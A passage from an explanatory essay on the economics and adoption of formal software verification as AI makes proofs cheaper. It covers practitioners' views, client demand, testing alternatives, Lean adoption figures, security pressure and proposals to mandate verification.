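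He does recommend formal methods for small, critical parts of databases, cryptography and operating systems, and for models of complicated designs. He demonstrated such a model with a trading platform, which is closer to ordinary business software than a kernel is. In the flaw it exposed, Alice offers Bob a stick, gets tired of waiting, and offers it to Carol, who accepts. Bob then accepts the old offer, and the platform takes the stick from Carol, who never offered it to anyone. The model checker found this sequence after exploring 53 states.

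But Wayne says these tools waste a team's time when bugs do little harm and the team can fix them quickly. He says even nuclear plants make do with thorough testing. He stresses this because he thinks much of the scepticism comes from people whose employers forced other design methods on them as miracle solutions.

Wayne was about to join Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools and sponsored the episode, so he had an interest in recommending tests, but he was already recommending them in 2019.

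### What Galois's clients would pay for

Mike Dodds learned from sales calls how little some companies would pay for fewer bugs. He first described this in a talk in late 2024, before AI had made proofs cheap, and published it through Galois. "No one cares about correctness," he says, though he admits that developers work hard to fix bugs. But they often won't pay for a higher standard than they already meet, because their plans already allow for some bugs and security flaws.

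He was surprised to find this even among companies whose products fly or drive. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no benefit in making its products more reliable, because it neither gained nor lost sales over reliability. It did care about compliance testing, because it couldn't sell the product without the millions of tests its engineers had to write by hand.

Clients also want results early. A few tests may find a bug on the first day, while a proof project can use up a client's whole budget on definitions. When Dodds proposed projects that would take four times as long and cost eight times as much, most clients didn't call back. One project that did go ahead was a proof about AWS's core cryptographic library, which engineers had already audited for years. Dodds calls this "gold plating". He says that if proof comes only after every cheaper method, its market is a tiny number of critical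 components at the most paranoid and best-funded organisations.

AI removes some of these obstacles. It can shorten the wait for a first result, and a formal model can be useful before anyone has proved anything about it. Tolmach and Klaus point out that engineers can use the model as a reference for fuzzing and regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken old behaviour. Formalization can also find bugs by itself, as it did in Anthropic's software kit. In Computer Things' *How to convince engineers that formal methods is cool*, Wayne says that only two ways of selling formal methods work consistently, which are finding a bug in a system the listeners use at work and showing that formal methods would have found one they have already fixed. Both take much less effort when an AI system can formalize the code.

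Clients can misunderstand what a proof covers, and making proofs cheaper won't fix that. Galois gave AWS a page of 30 or 40 caveats about its cryptographic proofs. Dodds says such caveats tend to get lost as engineers explain the result to executives and executives explain it to publicists, until the client announces that its system has no bugs. When a bug turns up three months later, the client blames the people who did the proof. This misunderstanding may become more common if verification spreads to teams without experts.

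### Requirements that keep changing

Many teams learn what their software should do by releasing it and watching how customers use it, so a specification may describe a product that nobody wants two months later.

Wayne answered this objection in 2019, arguing that a team can experiment first and verify once it knows what customers want. Some requirements also hold from the beginning, since no customer wants crashes, security holes, or a draft-storage program that randomly deletes chapters of a book.

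Sequent, a London start-up, sells proofs of such lasting requirements. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. For one type of Curve deposit pool, Sequent's AI tool has proved a limit on how much any user could extract from depositors by any sequence of actions. Curve's chief executive, Michael Egorov, says the company can prove the same limit again whenever the pool's code changes. The specification stays the same, so only the proof needs work, and that is the part AI does best.

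An online shop has lasting requirements, such as never charging twice for one order. But if it changes its discounts every week, somebody has to keep the rules for them up to date, and customers may notice discount errors more than any other bugs.

In *Scaling Correctness*, an Antithesis podcast episode, Marc Brooker says that early work on correctness helped AWS deliver software faster. This suggests that the effort can be worthwhile, but Brooker has mostly worked on infrastructure, and the episode also discusses how hard it is to apply correctness methods to user interfaces.

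### Cheaper tests

A team that has written down a property can test it instead of proving it, and Wayne recommends that most people go no further than testing. In the interview, he ran property-based tests on a function that should return the largest item in a list. A faulty version that looked at only the first three items failed on 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The tool simplifies failing lists to ones like this so that a person can see what went wrong.

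AI also lowers the cost of writing tests, which reduces the value of adding a proof. In a hypothetical example, a program's bugs would cost a firm $100,000, and $5,000 of AI-written tests would prevent 90% of that loss. A proof costing $15,000, including upkeep, would be worthwhile for a firm with no tests, but a firm that already had the tests would be spending $15,000 to avoid at most $10,000 in losses.

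Teams could still choose proof over tests if proof took little enough work. The team has already written the property for its tests, so a prover may be able to use it too. But the prover also needs a formal model of whatever the program runs on. A test doesn't need one because it runs the real program. Wayne (2026), in *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, describes this as a choice between breadth and fidelity. A checked design model covers every sequence of steps in a simplified system, while property-based tests cover a sample of them in the real one. Wayne says code verification can do both, but with far more work. If AI takes over most of that work, his argument for stopping at tests becomes weaker, at least for code whose environment somebody has already modelled.

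Testing has a large head start over formal verification. Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, has about a million users, according to the maintainer who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Its creator, David MacIver, now works at Antithesis, which is releasing similar tools for Rust, Go and other languages. Antithesis also sells a deterministic simulator, similar to the one AWS uses, that lets engineers replay any failure exactly. Its chief executive, Will Wilson, told Lazarus (2026) that AI is taking over a part of software development that "was actually never the slow part". He expects the bigger opportunity to be in the work that comes after the code is written.

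Jane Street, a trading firm with elaborate testing tools, has concluded that "tests aren't enough". It drew this conclusion from its experience with its programming language, whose type system rules out whole classes of error before a program runs. If the types prevent two threads from changing the same data unsafely, no AI agent can introduce that bug, except in a few deliberately allowed cases that the firm can track. It is hard to get such a guarantee from tests, and Jane Street has found that AI agents benefit greatly from it.

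### Teams that don't even test

Dodds has had clients ask whether a proof was the best use of their money when they had no test suite, and he says many projects have few tests or no code review. Such teams seem unlikely to start writing specifications. Even teams that do test must learn to think in invariants, a difficulty MacIver discusses in Antithesis' *Hypothesis vs. hallucinations*.

Language models could write the properties for them. In March 2026, Wayne looked at what beginners were getting from this and wrote *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. He found that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub, the code-sharing site, contained the word "Claude", which suggested to him that people had always been interested but lacked the skills. The specifications themselves disappointed him. One project had specifications in both TLA+ and Alloy. The Alloy one, for a program that decides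 which data to import, contained this, in plain notation:

```
definition:  import is allowed  =  the policy accepts unsigned data
                                   or the data is signed

property:    if the policy does not accept unsigned data
             and the data is not signed,
             then import is not allowed
```

The property follows directly from the definition, so checking it reveals almost nothing about the program. The file also contained an error that stopped it from running, so its author can't have checked it. A more useful property would cover several steps, since the program might approve unsigned data and then import it after an administrator has tightened the policy. Wayne says this pattern, in which something stops being true between the check and the action, recurs in distributed systems.

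Wayne wondered how much AI lowers the skill needed for formal methods. If it cuts the necessary practice from 80 hours to 20, many more people can use them, but a cut to 75 changes little. *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* is more hopeful, saying that AI makes formal methods more feasible and easier. Wayne also warned that his article might be "laughably obsolete" by June. In July, he said it was still the client's job to state what a design should do, but he was relying on his March tests, and stronger models have come out since.

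### Attackers, generated code and auditors

The argument that 99% correct is good enough depends on users running into bugs only by accident. A flaw that one user in a million would hit may cost a firm almost nothing until an attacker looks for it. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences are no longer enough. If attackers raised the cost of the remaining bugs in the earlier example from $10,000 to $50,000, the $15,000 proof would be worth buying.

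Charles Cooper, Sequent's chief executive, also leads Vyper, a programming language for blockchain programs. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler, and two years later attackers used it to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. According to Dina, Cooper thinks banks and governments are losing the protection they have long had from outsiders being unable to read their old code. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes verification scale, defenders can prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch each one.

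This is the best reason to expect more demand than Wayne expects, but it applies mainly to software that attackers can reach and to properties that keep them out. A bug that miscalculates a discount won't attract many hackers. Verification also competes with other defences. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used codebases, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. It also recommends investing in other measures that can cover larger codebases and reliably produce results sooner.

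The volume of AI-written code adds to the pressure to adopt verification. Jane Street spent 25 years telling people it had no interest in formal methods, apart from special cases such as hardware. It is now building a formal methods team because models make proofs easier and because its people spend so much time checking code that agents write, which the firm finds overly complicated and full of odd bugs. Jane Street's experience supports Kleppmann's argument about review, though the firm hopes only to reduce some of the reviewing work.

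Jane Street is unusually receptive to verification. It controls its own programming language, OxCaml, and says its programmers get angry when new type-system features arrive too slowly. Dodds, by contrast, warns that rewriting software in an unfamiliar language can make a team harder to staff.

Customers and regulators could also create demand. Cryptography and blockchain firms already pay outsiders to audit their code, and Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says formal methods are becoming more common in these audits as AI tools improve. Once one exchange can show depositors a proof, its rivals may feel they need one.

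Certification requirements can also slow adoption. Dodds says they often demand particular kinds of testing, so a firm that adds a proof may still have to do all the tests. It took 18 years from CompCert's public release before one of its users could claim certification credit for it. A rule that let a proof replace some of the millions of handwritten tests would give Dodds's reluctant client a reason to buy a proof, even if the client still didn't care about correctness.

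### Adoption by December 2026

Huisman, Gurov and Malkis noted in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* that despite many success stories, industrial practice did not really seem to be changing. They thought the gap between what formal methods could do and what developers did might even be growing.

The broadest figures for 2026 come from Lean FRO. By June, people had installed Lean's editor extension more than 250,000 times, 143,000 of them in VS Code, a popular code editor, and 107,000 through a registry for other editors. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean. These totals include mathematicians and students, and someone who uses two editors may count twice. Even if every installation belonged to a different programmer who verified software, those programmers would make up less than 1% of the 30 million in the earlier illustration.

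Lean FRO's list of industrial users includes AWS, Google, Microsoft, the AI company Mistral and the blockchain company Nethermind. A company can be listed because one specialist team uses Lean, so the list is weak evidence that the company's other programmers do.

Investors are optimistic. On 29 October, &Truth announced $70 million in seed funding for tools that check code in many languages and produce proofs others can inspect (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Its founders are Ilya Sergey, whose group built Veil; Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 16 others; and Chris Hsu, a former investment executive (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). Sequent has raised $2.2 million. These investments reflect what investors expect, but customers may not agree.

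| Organisation | Step taken | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Verifying its main cryptographic library in Lean | Under way, with a specialist team |
| Jane Street | Building a formal-methods team | Interviewing candidates |
| Curve | Buying proofs from Sequent | One property of one type of pool |
| &Truth | Building verification tools on Lean | Funded, with the tools in development |

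None of this suggests that most developers will soon write specifications as they write tests. Wayne is getting more business, and more people are trying to generate specifications, but he and Galois still describe a small field. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, which argues for much wider use of verification, calls verified systems "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another".

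If "mainstream" means that most programmers build on components specialists have verified, the work of 2026 brought formal verification much closer to it. But few users benefit from the proofs yet. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, for example, don't cover the processors in most laptops and servers. Somebody still has to produce proofs for the versions people use and update them for every release.

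Verification hidden inside tools is already mainstream for a few narrow properties. AWS customers get automated checks on access rules and networks through IAM Access Analyzer and VPC Reachability Analyzer, which Software Engineering Daily lists among the products built on the work of Cook's group. Customers can use both without knowing any logic. Type systems check far more code every day. Solvers and type checkers could do this work without language models, but AI could extend it to properties that used to require handwritten proofs. Galois wants verification to become "invisible, composable, and ambient". The obstacle is that proof tools don't work together, and the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of things like C, memory and concurrency.

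### Adoption by mandate

Many safety proponents don't expect the market alone to make teams adopt verification. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to run only programs that come with a proof, and Tegmark wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits. Dalrymple's first programme relied on rival countries and companies agreeing to use safeguards, but ARIA has since become less hopeful that they will.

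There is an economic case for requiring verification, since developers who ignore risks to others won't count them when deciding whether to pay for a proof. But the maintainer of Hypothesis argues in his talk that restricting AI to producing verified tools would be uncompetitive, because explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He adds that the restriction would be unstable, because someone could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out automatically and asks again. The restriction would therefore have to cover how people use a verified tool as well as how they build it.

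A mandate would also have to specify what firms must prove. Dodds's client did its compliance tests because it couldn't sell without them, and a firm that needs a proof for the same reason will look for the easiest one that qualifies. If the law required only "a proof", a sorting function that always returns an empty list could pass with a proof that its output is sorted. A regulator could prevent this for memory safety, because one definition covers every program in a language. For a DNA synthesiser that must be safe for humans, the regulator would first have to write a specification of that safety, and Dodds thinks nobody knows how to write one.

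For now, safety proponents are also helping voluntary adoption. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, co-led Sequent's round through his investment firm. &Truth says its funders are leaders in AI safety and venture capital but doesn't name them. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is a partner in the project to verify Signal. Signal's users would benefit without reading a specification or being required to do anything.
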